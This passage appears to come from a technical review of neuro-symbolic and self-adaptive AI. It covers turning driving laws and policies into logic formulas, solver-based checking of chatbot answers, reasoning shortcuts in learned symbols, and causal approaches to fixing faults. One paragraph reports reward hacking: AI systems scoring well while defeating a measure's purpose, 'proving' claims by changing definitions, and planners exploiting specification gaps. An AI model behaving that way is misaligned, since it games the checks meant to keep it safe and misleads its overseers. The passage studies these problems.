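Real requirements are much harder. The robot instructions average nine words, while sections of Virginia's driving law average 273. The four first attempts all had the same meaning for 86.7 per cent of the robot instructions, but for only 25 per cent of the driving laws. Missing vocabulary was a common cause of trouble. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists offences such as speeding and following too closely, but the final formula came out as "never drive aggressively", with one symbol standing for all of them. Distances and speeds were also often lost because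 the vocabulary had no symbols for them.

Saha and colleagues report that formulas for 89 of 106 driving laws (83.9 per cent) passed a human check. For each formula, a program produced one short sequence of events that broke it, and reviewers decided whether those events also broke the law. A formula that passes forbids at least one thing it should, but Saha and colleagues acknowledge that it could still be wrong about other cases.

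Their own showcase example illustrates the gap. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. With shortened names, the formula is:

G ((siren ∧ ¬officer) → F (stopped ∧ ((stopped U released) ∨ G stopped)))

Here "stopped" means stopped at the edge of the road, away from any junction, and "released" is true whenever either no emergency vehicle is approaching or an officer is directing traffic. Suppose a driver ignores an ambulance and parks at the roadside ten minutes later. By then the car has stopped and the ambulance is gone, so the driver has satisfied the formula. The reviewers' check would miss this because it covers only behaviour that the formula forbids.

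### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a service that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues; first released as a preprint by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A language model translates the policy into variables and rules. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If the conclusion follows from the premises and the policy, the solver returns "valid". If the answer could be right or wrong depending on facts nobody mentioned, the solver returns one example where it is right and one where it is wrong.

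In the paper's running example, a senior citizen has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers that this is not enough, since admission with the senior discount and tax comes to $35.75. But the policy also lets visitors buy credit at 60 cents on the dollar, and a visitor who uses $15 of credit pays about $35.34, even with a smaller discount. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer as correct when the researchers asked them to judge it.

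An and colleagues report a "soundness" of more than 99 per cent. They ran 563 question-and-answer pairs through the service three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions:

| | Approved | Not approved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 |
| Incorrect answers | 10 | 548 |

Soundness here is one minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4 per cent. It measures the whole service, including the solver, rather than the accuracy of the translations. A service that approved nothing would score 100 per cent. This one approved only 14.9 per cent of the correct answers, and 10 of its 179 approvals (5.6 per cent) were wrong. A panel of three language models without a solver approved 366 correct answers and 30 incorrect ones.

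An and colleagues accept the low approval rate because a company can revise a rejected answer or pass it to an employee, while a wrong promise to a customer may be costly. That makes sense for a chatbot but less sense for a robot that needs a lower speed limit, because if the check rejects the new limit, the robot keeps the old, more dangerous one. The test was also somewhat artificial, since the researchers made most of the incorrect answers by mechanically changing correct ones, for instance by deleting a condition.

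### VERAFI

*VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) uses the same Amazon technology to help a language model answer questions about company accounts, and reports 94.7 per cent factual correctness. Another language model gave the final answers that score, so it does not measure how accurately the system translates accounting rules into logic.

No solver checks VERAFI's answers either. The system translates accounting rules into formulas with English equivalents, such as "currentRatio is equal to currentAssets / currentLiabilities", and puts them in the model's prompt as guidance, but nothing ensures that the model follows them. According to the paper's text, both versions go into the prompt, but the published algorithm and prompt template insert only the English one.

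Most of the improvement came from adding tools. With document search alone, the model scored 52.4 per cent. A calculator, a programming tool and web search raised this to 90.4 per cent, and the rules added the last 4.3 points. Akinfaderin and Subramanian don't state how many questions they used, but their search scores are all consistent with a test of 21 questions. If so, 4.3 points is less than one question. *VERAFI* therefore provides evidence that tools help with financial questions, but little evidence about formal rules.

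### Why consistent rules can miss the intention

A set of rules is consistent if at least one possible situation makes all of them true. This is a weak requirement, and the two Potsdam formulas together meet it even though one doesn't cover merging and the other doesn't cover heavy traffic.

A solver can detect some translation errors but not others. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) describes two that language models make when they translate reasoning about programs into formulas. One is to turn the instruction "x = x + 1", which increases x by one, into an equation. No number equals itself plus one, so a solver finds the contradiction immediately. The other is to leave out a condition mentioned earlier, such as an upper bound on x. The resulting formula is usually consistent but describes a different problem, so the solver does not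 detect the error.

Even a perfect translation doesn't help if the original sentence misstates the goal. If the hospital requires only that its robot never hits anyone, a robot that never leaves its charging bay meets the requirement. Engineers therefore distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. The hospital could add that every delivery must eventually arrive. But if "arrive" means that the robot has reached the ward's door, the robot can leave the medicines outside a locked ward and still meet the requirement.

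The Potsdam group relates this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on a measure while defeating the measure's purpose. It also mentions cases where a system "proves" a claim by changing the definitions. Gaps like these matter more in a self-adaptive system, because a planner that searches thousands of possible changes for one that passes the check may well find a gap in the specification that an engineer writing a single rule might never come across.

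### Ways to catch a wrong translation

A program can find some mistakes in a rule without comparing it with the original instructions. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a conventional program to find syntax errors and rules that have no effect, and a language model to compare the rules' meaning with the original instructions. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) train a translator with a verifier's results as the reward, so that it learns to write formulas that pass. But a new sentence has no reference formula to compare the result with, so the verifier cannot confirm that the meaning is right.

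Back-translation is one way to check whether a formula is faithful to the rule it came from. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a language model to turn a legal rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they are not, a language model identifies which step went wrong and repairs it. On 150 rules from Texas traffic law, Claude Opus 4.6 produced equivalent formulas for 44.7 per cent at first and 85.3 per cent after up to three rounds of repair.

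These rates measure agreement, not correctness. If the first formula leaves out a condition, the English version will leave it out too, and the second formula will match the first. One of the researchers judged 25 of the formulas without knowing which had matched. Thirteen of the 14 matching formulas were faithful to the law, but so were eight of the 11 that didn't match. In this small sample, a match was a good sign of faithfulness, though mismatches were often false alarms. Amrollahi and colleagues warn against using even the matching formulas in safety-critical systems unless an expert in formal methods has reviewed them.

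Redundant translation instead compares the outputs of several translators. Amazon's service uses three language models and by default requires all three to agree. Compared with a single translation, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is acceptable for a refund question but too slow for a robot that is already sliding. *NeuroSTAR* also accepts a formula whenever all its translators agree, on the grounds that unanimous translations are right much more often than wrong. However, agreement is weaker evidence when the translators tend to make the same mistakes.

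Concrete test cases are easier for people to judge than formulas. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* uses a language model to generate specific examples of a problem and a solver to check the general formula against them. A single example would have exposed the error in the Potsdam translation. If a car moves into a gap in heavy traffic that is barely longer than the car, the rules should forbid it, but neither formula applies. Thinking of the right example is the hard part. Amazon's service uses a solver to generate test cases from the rules themselves. This helps find cases that the rules get wrong, but it is less likely to reveal a case that they leave out.

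The remaining option is expert review. An and colleagues had people correct the automatic translation of Ryanair's refund policy, which took several hours. The policy refuses refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated, with a separate exception for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation missed the connection and made the two rules contradict each other. After the corrections, the service made no wrong approvals in 62 tests, compared with two before, and it approved 45.5 per cent of correct answers instead of 25 per cent. Only about a third of the tests were new to the reviewers, so these figures may somewhat overstate the improvement. The reviewers also found questions that no translator could have answered, such as whether passengers who take a flight that is five hours late can still get a refund.

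Experts can make mistakes when they read formal rules, too. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to rules about who may access computer systems. On the hardest task, the reviewers were right 39 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent when they had readable summaries of what each set of rules allowed. Amazon's service also shows its rules in structured English, which it builds from fixed templates so that a language model can't introduce new errors at this step.

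Experts can spend hours reviewing a rule before a robot goes into service, but not while the robot waits in a wet corridor. The hospital could therefore have them approve the wording and formula of the speed rule in advance and let the robot change only the number in it, which requires no new translation.

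## Making learned symbols mean what the rules assume

Even with an approved speed rule, the robot slows down on wet floors only if its camera network outputs "wet" there. Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol in a rule and the thing in the world it should stand for. The word "wet" is only a name to a solver, and training determines when the network outputs it. Engineers easily take the link for granted because they chose the word themselves.

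A rule base may use dozens of symbols, and labelling every training picture for each of them is expensive. For many neuro-symbolic systems, engineers therefore label each picture only with the right final decision, such as "slow" or "normal speed". Training then adjusts the network until the rules turn its symbols into those decisions. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview of how this can go wrong. The network can learn a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still satisfies the rules and the training labels.

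### Right decisions from wrong symbols

Suppose a car has to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and engineers train its network on dashcam pictures labelled only "stop" or "go". The network may learn to output only "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and the car would still stop whenever it should.

To define this exactly, let g be the true state of a scene, α(g) the symbols that the network outputs for it, and β the decision that the rules derive from a set of symbols. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

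β(α(g)) = β(g) for every state g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible state.

The equation compares only decisions, so testing the car's decisions under the same rules can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended mapping. Marconato and colleagues show that shortcuts can remain even with correct rules, error-free labels and unlimited pictures of every combination of lights and pedestrians. Switching frameworks doesn't help either, because every framework that applies the rules faithfully allows the same one-to-one and many-to-one remappings of states.

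The driving example is small enough to count the shortcuts. A scene can contain neither a red light nor a pedestrian, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. "Neither" is the only state that leads to "go", so the network must map it to itself. The other three states all lead to "stop", so the network can map each to any of the three. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that fit every label, of which one is the intended mapping and 26 are shortcuts.

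In general, M states that lead to the same decision multiply the number of mappings that fit by M^M. Adding one more symbol, a green light that must be on before the car may go, produces eight states. Seven of them lead to "stop", so 7⁷, or 823,543, mappings fit.

None of this matters as long as the car only has to make the decisions it was trained on. The trouble appears when an ambulance uses the same network with a rule for emergencies: it may pass red lights, but must still stop for pedestrians. With the shortcut described above, this happens:

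| Scene | Network's symbols | Normal decision | Emergency decision | Correct emergency decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

Of the 27 mappings, 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one kind of scene. Another eight would make it wait at red lights for no reason. Only four give the right decision every time.

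Some tasks have no shortcuts. In a standard test, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits from the sums of pairs. If the training data include all pairs of digits and the same network processes each picture separately, only the intended meanings fit. Two fours, for example, add up to 8, and only 4 gives 8 when added to itself. With fewer pairs, shortcuts return. If the data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network can output 3 for a four, 6 for a five, 1 for a three and 4 for a two, and both sums will be right.

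Marra and colleagues describe a version with even less supervision. The network receives three pictures and only has to label them so that the first two digits add up to the third. It can then output zero for every picture, since 0 + 0 = 0. Ordinary digit addition rules this out because the sum is a known number. A robot that retrained its network only to make its own symbols agree with each other would have no outside fact to correct it.

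### Why a verified rule change can still fail

A self-adaptive system is especially exposed to this problem because it keeps applying old symbols in new rules. Suppose the hospital robot has learned the symbols "wet" and "person" from its drivers' speeds and a rule that it must go slowly if the floor is wet or a person is near. The hospital then fits tyres that grip wet tiles well. The robot proposes to drop the limit for wet floors and keep the one for people, and a solver confirms that under the new rule the robot always goes slowly when "person" is true. If the network has learned to output "wet" for people, the robot will now pass patients at full speed. The proof is still correct, because it only covers what the robot does when the network outputs "person", not whether the network outputs "person" when someone is near.

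The robot's records would not reveal the mistake. The trace of an earlier slowdown beside a patient would give a wet floor as the reason, which is plausible in a hospital. A contract that checks symbols passed from the network to the rules would also accept this one, because its format and timestamp are valid. Confidence scores may not help either, because neuro-symbolic networks tend to be very confident even about badly grounded symbols, according to Marconato and colleagues. Engineers also can't compensate for a wrong meaning by adding a safety margin, as they might for a slightly inaccurate distance reading.

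Adding a symbol can spread an existing error. If engineers retrain the car's network with a new rule about stop signs, it may also learn to treat stop signs as red lights, because both lead to "stop". The symbol "red light" then covers three different things, and any later rule that depends on distinguishing them will fail.

### Learning one task after another

*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in systems that learn a series of tasks. The rules and the pictures can change from one task to the next, but each symbol is supposed to keep its meaning. The experiments used DeepProbLog, a framework that keeps rules as logic programs.

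Networks in such a series also suffer from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what they learned from old ones. In one of the 2023 test series, the network learns digit addition in nine steps, starting with sums of 0 and 1 and ending with 16 and 17. Small digits stop appearing once the sums are large enough, and DeepProbLog then quickly forgets them. A common remedy is to store a few old examples and mix them into later training. Explicit rules help because the system can't forget the step from symbols to answer. But it must store the old rules along with the old examples so that it can still check its symbols against the old answers.

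But stored examples with correct answers don't ensure that symbols keep their meanings. In another series of tasks, the network has to decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the network learns both colours correctly. The second contains only green and blue ones. The network can then use one symbol for grey and green and another for red and blue, and still answer every question in both tasks correctly, including the stored ones. If it does, it will classify a grey object and a green one as the same colour when a later task pairs them.

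In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proposed a remedy called COOL. It uses a few examples with labels for every symbol to help the network learn the right meanings early. During later training, it penalizes changes to the network's symbols for stored pictures, whereas ordinary rehearsal checks only the final answers. They proved an upper bound on the average error over all tasks, and this bound rises the more the network's symbols for old pictures change. In experiments on three series of tasks, COOL learned better symbols than the existing strategies and was more accurate on past tasks and on unfamiliar data.

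COOL depends on the symbols having the right meanings at the start, because its penalty preserves wrong meanings too. It also needs labels for the symbols, even though these systems were meant to avoid needing such labels. The test series used digits and computer-generated objects, which are much simpler than a hospital corridor. The 2026 overview still relies on these 2023 experiments when discussing continual learning.

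### Searching for shortcuts before training

Engineers can look for shortcuts before training, because the possible shortcuts depend mainly on the rules and which states appear in the data. RSBench, a collection of test tasks (Bortolotti et al., 2024), includes a program that estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use a solver to determine whether a task allows any. They write the rules and training examples as constraints, exclude the intended meanings, and have the solver search for another assignment of meanings that fits. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for.

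They tested this on eight RSBench tasks and stopped each search at 10,000 solutions. They also repeated the search with the requirement that meanings be one-to-one, so that no two network outputs share a meaning. Finally, they tried to repair each task by adding facts of the form "this output means 3" until only the intended meanings were left:

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Facts added by the main repair method |
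|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (comparing two bits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (adding digits 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (adding digits 0 to 9) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (arithmetic) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (comparing objects) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | Failed |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
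| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | Failed |

Requiring one-to-one meanings removed every shortcut in two of the eight tasks, including MNIST-Half, whose training examples are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two examples determine the meanings of zero and one. For the other digits, the network could output 3 for a two, 2 for a three and 3 for a four, which gives the right sums but uses 3 twice. The other shortcut outputs 1 for a three, but 1 is already the output for a one.

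The requirement doesn't help when a swap leaves every answer unchanged. If the only facts about four digits are that the first and last add up to 3 and so do the middle two, eight one-to-one assignments fit. The requirement is also only a condition in the solver's search, so engineers would still have to make the trained network obey it. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) attempts this by encoding rules and constraints in a single matrix used during training.

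The repairs look less impressive for the larger tasks, because the method had to add a fact stating the meaning of every network output, 21 for BDD-OIA and eight for Kandinsky. The failures are also hard to explain. Each round permanently fixes the meaning of one more output, so 21 rounds should have been enough for SDD-OIA, but the method failed within its limit of 100. A version that chose outputs at random repaired CLE4EVR in 80 per cent of runs and failed on both driving tasks.

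For the four tasks without digits, Takemura and colleagues used only two to eight made-up training examples. A full training set would add constraints and might leave fewer shortcuts. The shortcut counts also depend on how the researchers translated these tasks. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, notes that Takemura and colleagues' framework gives all outputs one shared list of possible values. That suits digits, but CLE4EVR has separate lists for colour, shape, material and size, with ten values in all, and their paper doesn't explain how these became eight shared values.

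Xu shows that such a translation can greatly affect the results. The April analysis also studies symmetry, which means that relabelling the values in one solution produces another. When Xu padded the CLE4EVR lists to the same length and applied one relabelling to all of them, symmetry failed to account for 91 per cent of pairs of solutions. With a separate relabelling for each list, it accounted for every pair. In the padded version, which shapes were interchangeable depended on their order in a configuration file. Xu doesn't claim that the published counts are wrong, and the objection doesn't affect the two tasks with digits in which one-to-one meanings removed all shortcuts.

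A solver lists the shortcuts a network could learn, but many of them may never occur. Xu trained ten networks on each of RSBench's digit-arithmetic tasks and found 94 cases in which the digits were wrong but the result was right. All 94 occurred where a product was zero, so one digit had to be zero but the other could be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all the cases occurred with 7 instead. The networks could also have learned shortcuts for twelve other ambiguous results, but none did. Ordinary misreadings of single digits would account for about 6.2 of the 9.4 cases per run, so only about a third of the cases need another explanation.

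Even so, before changing a rule, an engineer could have a solver list the mappings that fit the old training data and test the new rule with each one. In the driving example, this would reveal the 15 mappings that endanger pedestrians before anyone installed the emergency rule. Takemura and colleagues' searches took about half a second or less, even with 21 outputs, but in the worst case the search becomes impractical as the number of symbols grows. The check also would not show which mapping the network had learned.

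### What extra labels and constraints can remove

For the driving example, it is possible to work out how many of the 27 mappings each remedy leaves:

| Added to the "stop" and "go" labels | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Different states must get different symbols | 6 |
| Correct decisions under the emergency rule | 4 |
| Correct "pedestrian" labels for all four states | 4 |
| Correct labels for both symbols, except in scenes that contain both | 3 |
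| Correct labels for both symbols in all four states | 1 |
| One network sees only the traffic light, the other only the road | 1 |

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, or labelling the symbols themselves. But as the table shows, the labels may have to cover every combination of symbol values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no symbol. A large pretrained model could write the labels, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models can get even basic concepts wrong.

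Training on several tasks together works only if the tasks require different distinctions. The emergency rule separates pedestrians from red lights, but it doesn't determine whether a scene with a pedestrian also contains a red light. Learning digit sums and products together can remove shortcuts that remain when the second task is only to decide which digit is larger. Engineers can also add a rule, for example that a traffic light is never red and green at once. This isn't always possible, since adding a rule to arithmetic would change what addition means.

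A network can also learn to reconstruct the original picture from its symbols. This discourages it from using one symbol for two different digits, because the symbol wouldn't determine which digit to draw. It doesn't prevent a swap, since a network that always outputs 4 for a two can still learn to draw a two from a 4. Reconstruction is also difficult for street scenes, where a pedestrian is a small part of a crowded picture.

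Giving each network only the relevant part of the picture removes all the shortcuts in the driving example. A network whose input shows only traffic lights can't use "red light" to mean "pedestrian". But another program must first find the lights and the people, and its mistakes affect every later step.

### Prototype networks

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduce the number of labels by using prototypes. A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which serves as a point in space. The prototype m_c for a concept c is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability that a new picture x, with point z, shows concept c depends on its distance from each prototype:

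p(c | x) = exp(−‖z − m_c‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖z − m_k‖²)

The sum runs over all concepts that compete with c, such as the ten digits. Training moves the points so that the rules give the right answers, but a picture's distance from each prototype also affects how far and in which direction its point moves. A picture that resembles the labelled 4 is therefore more likely to end up as a 4 than as another digit that also fits the addition problem.

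Andolfi and Giunchiglia tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd with one labelled picture of each of the ten digits. They measured digit recognition with an F1 score, which combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The prototypes raised DeepProbLog's score from 4 per cent to 96 per cent, and the scores of two other frameworks from about 5 per cent to at least 95 per cent. Pretraining DeepProbLog's ordinary network on the same ten pictures, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave a score of only 55 per cent.

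On Kand-Logic, a task with coloured shapes, the score rose from 25 to 94 per cent. But pretraining on labelled pictures already gave 91 per cent, so most of the improvement came from having labels.

Which concepts have labels also matters. Labelling every four and nine in MNIST-EvenOdd, but no other digits, gave DeepProbLog a score of 1 per cent, far worse than labelling one example of each digit. Prototypes have a similar weakness, and on Kand-Logic their score fell from 94 to 65 per cent when one concept had no labelled example and to 42 per cent when two had none. This is a problem for a robot that meets something new, because nobody has labelled an example of it yet.

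The method also assumes that pictures of the same concept form a cluster. This is reasonable for single digits but less so for street scenes, which may show pedestrians, lights and cars at once. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 BDD-OIA pictures for all 21 concepts, the F1 score rose only from 8 to 16 per cent, with a reported variation of 15 points. The network used a wider range of symbols than before, but most were still wrong.

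No other remedy has solved the problem on BDD-OIA either. Of the ten strategies that Marconato and colleagues compare, four, including concept supervision and prototypes, did not prevent every shortcut, and researchers have not yet tested the other six on this task.

When engineers can't remove the shortcuts, they may still be able to identify the affected symbols. A method called *bears* trains five to ten networks that all make the right decisions, and encourages them to learn different meanings for the symbols. One may use "red light" for pedestrians while another does the opposite, but all agree about green lights. Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for the symbols whose meanings differ and high confidence for "green light". Engineers can then label the pictures on which the networks disagree most, which takes fewer labels than choosing pictures in other ways.

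When the networks disagree about a symbol, the hospital robot could treat it as unknown and leave any rule change that depends on it to a person. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, however, because the networks may all have learned the same wrong meaning. For the tyre change, the hospital would therefore do better to photograph people on dry floors and wet corridors with nobody in them, label the pictures for both symbols, and test the network on them before the robot drops its wet-floor limit.

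## Proposing a change when conditions shift

Suppose the hospital's cleaners switch to a new floor polish that leaves the tiles slippery even when dry. The camera network correctly outputs "dry", the speed rule allows one metre per second, and the robot starts to overshoot when it brakes. No check of the rule or of the network's labels would have revealed this in advance. The robot has to detect the problem from its own driving, find the cause and propose a remedy.

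### Noticing that something has changed

A drift test compares recent data with data from normal operation. One classic test, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small errors that would mean little on their own:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the latest error, such as how far the robot overshot its predicted stopping point, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold. With an allowance of 2 centimetres, a threshold of 10 and an overshoot of 5 centimetres at every stop, the sum rises to 3, 6, 9 and then 12, so the alarm goes off at the fourth stop. A lower threshold would detect the polish sooner but cause more false alarms. Drift tests can also react to changes that don't matter. If the test monitors camera images, for example, repainting the walls may set it off.

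A violated rule is a clearer signal, but it comes after something has gone wrong. *POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines a fast response with a slow one. In its example, a web service takes 900 milliseconds to respond when the limit is 750. A fixed rule immediately reduces the processing each request gets. A language model then looks up similar incidents, uses a predictive model to test a remedy such as adding a server, and submits its plan to a verifier. In a preliminary evaluation on SWITCH, a test system with AI components, POLARIS cut the median response time by 27.3 per cent compared with an existing method. The hospital robot could likewise slow down everywhere immediately and look for the cause afterwards.

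A plan can also fail, as when the robot drives up to a ward door and the door doesn't open. This failure is the most specific signal, because it identifies the step where the robot's expectations were wrong.

None of these alarms shows what has changed. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (2025) argues that people who monitor complex systems often need an explanation as well as an alarm. It proposes a method for identifying the causally relevant features, so that people know where to intervene.

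### Using structure to find the cause

A single fault can cause several symptoms. If a robot's camera fails, the software that combines its sensors and the network that recognises objects will both produce bad results, and a system that treats each symptom separately may reconfigure a network that works. *Who Is Responsible?* (Wiedholz, Paintner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with explicit rules and a map of the dependencies between the robot's programs. Each rule names a symptom, its urgency and several possible remedies, with an estimated chance of success for each. Since the object recogniser depends on the camera, the system restarts the camera first.

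Wiedholz and colleagues tested this on a standard underwater-robot scenario and on a perception task. Their system identified root causes among simultaneous faults, made fewer unnecessary changes, and performed comparably to methods designed for one fault at a time. But engineers have to anticipate every symptom and list its remedies, so the list may lack the right remedy for a problem nobody foresaw, such as floor polish.

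### The causal loop

In 2025, Christian Adriano and colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute designed a more general procedure that combines logical rules, a causal model and a neural network. *Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* extends this combination. The procedure might work like this on the polished floor.

The system monitors records of the network's behaviour for distribution shifts and violated safety rules. In this example, it finds that the robot has been stopping late outside ward 4.

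**Infer possible explanations.** Abduction is reasoning backwards from an observation to what could have caused it. A hypothesis H explains an observation O, given background knowledge K, if

K ∪ H ⊨ O, and K ∪ H contains no contradiction.

Suppose the rules list three causes of late stops: worn tyres, a slippery floor and a heavy load. Worn tyres would also cause late stops in the lobby, but the robot's records show normal stops there. The evidence therefore contradicts the worn-tyre hypothesis, leaving the other two.

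**Testing interventions in the causal model.** Heavy deliveries go out in the morning, just after the cleaners have finished, so late stops and heavy loads appear together in the records, but lighter loads wouldn't necessarily help. An intervention, written do(load = half), sets a variable in the model directly, ignoring its usual causes. In a simple model, the stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, μ the grip and g the acceleration due to gravity. With a grip of 0.1 and a speed of one metre per second, the robot needs 51 centimetres to stop. Halving the load doesn't change this distance, because mass isn't in the formula, but halving the speed reduces it to 13 centimetres. The system looks for small changes that explain a lot, such as a lower speed limit outside ward 4.

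**Retrain from a warm start.** The chosen intervention then guides the network's retraining. Training begins with the current weights instead of random ones (a warm start), so the network doesn't have to relearn how to turn corners. Its new behaviour produces new records, which the system uses to refine the rules and the causal model.

The system tests interventions in its model rather than in the actual corridor. If the model leaves out an important variable, these tests can make the wrong remedy look best, and the result will look just as exact as a correct one.

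### Why a causal model might adapt faster

*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* gives no results for this loop, but there is a theoretical reason to expect causal models to adapt quickly. Suppose that the new polish raises the share of slippery floors from 10 to 50 per cent, while slippery floors cause late stops as often as before:

| Probability | Before | After |
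|---|---|---|
| Floor is slippery | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Late stop, if slippery | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Late stop, if not slippery | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Late stop overall | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Floor is slippery, if the stop was late | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Floor is slippery, if the stop was normal | 0.06 | 0.38 |

A model that runs from cause to effect stores the first three numbers and has to update only one, whereas a model of the same data that runs from effect to cause stores the last three and has to update them all. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) shows that the causal model adapts many times faster when the change affects the cause. But an agent whose model is wrong may have to update many parts of it after a single change.

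CRAFTER, which derives causal graphs for networks of connected devices, provides some experimental support. At the self-adaptation conference SEAMS (2026), researchers reported that it adapted 25 per cent better than methods based on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This figure measures performance and doesn't show that the individual changes were safe.

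Willig, Woydt and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Causal Dynamics Matter* that interventions can also change the causal structure itself. For example, if the robot starts to avoid ward 4 by driving past the X-ray department, staff there may move their trolleys out of the corridor or start using the robot's lift. The second detour may then have a different effect from the first, and an average over past detours would be misleading.

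### Chimera's simulated shop

Akarlar (2025), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, tested a combination of language model, rules and causal model on business decisions. The agent, called Chimera, sets an online shop's prices and advertising budget for 52 simulated weeks. Each week GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, proposes three actions. A rule checker corrects or rejects forbidden ones, such as selling below cost, and a causal model estimates the effect of the rest on profit and customer trust:

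τ(a, s) = E[Y | do(A = a), S = s] − E[Y | do(A = a₀), S = s]

The effect of action a is its expected outcome Y in the shop's current state s, minus the expected outcome of changing nothing. The causal model retrains every ten weeks on the shop's latest data.

Akarlar compared Chimera with GPT-4o alone and with GPT-4o plus rules. The instructions favoured either high sales or high margins:

| Agent | Profit when favouring sales | Profit when favouring margins |
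|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | −$99,000 | $1.62 million |
| GPT-4o with rules | $0.65 million | $1.70 million |
| Chimera | $1.52 million | $1.96 million |

In the margin scenario, GPT-4o alone also cut customer trust by 48.6 per cent, while Chimera raised it by 10.8 per cent. But Chimera was told to pursue long-term profit and trust, whereas GPT-4o alone was given a narrower goal, such as maximising profit through volume. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the causal model and how much from the better instructions. Each agent also seems to have been run only once in each scenario. Akarlar describes the benchmark as 156 simulated weeks, but a single 52-week run for each of three agents in two scenarios would total 312. Only the instructions changed between scenarios, not the market, so the experiment provides little evidence about adaptation to new conditions.

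Akarlar formally verified one part, the rule checker's corrections. A model checker examined them over 52 weeks, with four possible price changes and six advertising budgets, and found no violation in about 174 million generated states. This is evidence that the corrections enforce limits such as the minimum price. The verification doesn't cover the causal forecasts, and nothing verifies the causal model after it retrains.

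### Repairing computing infrastructure

Computer networks produce huge numbers of log messages, and one fault can trigger hundreds. *NeSy-Edge* (Ye, Lapkovskis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads these logs on a small local machine, finds the likely cause of a fault and recommends a repair.

It first turns each message into a standard event type. Familiar messages need only a lookup, similar ones go through a search for the closest match, and a small language model handles the rest. The system then counts events per minute and looks for causal links between them by minimising

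L(X, W, A) + λ_W‖W ∘ W_mask‖₁ + λ_A‖A ∘ A_mask‖₁

L measures how badly the links fit the event counts X. W contains the strengths of links within the same minute, and A contains those from one minute to the next. The two masks set a penalty for each link, based on earlier incidents. If disk failures have led to write errors before, that link gets a small penalty. An unfamiliar link gets a larger one, and a link from write errors to disk failures gets the largest. The search therefore favours a few plausible links over many accidental ones. The same penalties could make the search less effective after a real change, though, because a new kind of fault that reverses a familiar link needs stronger evidence.

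Finally, the system follows the links back to possible causes and compares them with past cases. It consults a larger language model in the cloud only if the answer is still unclear.

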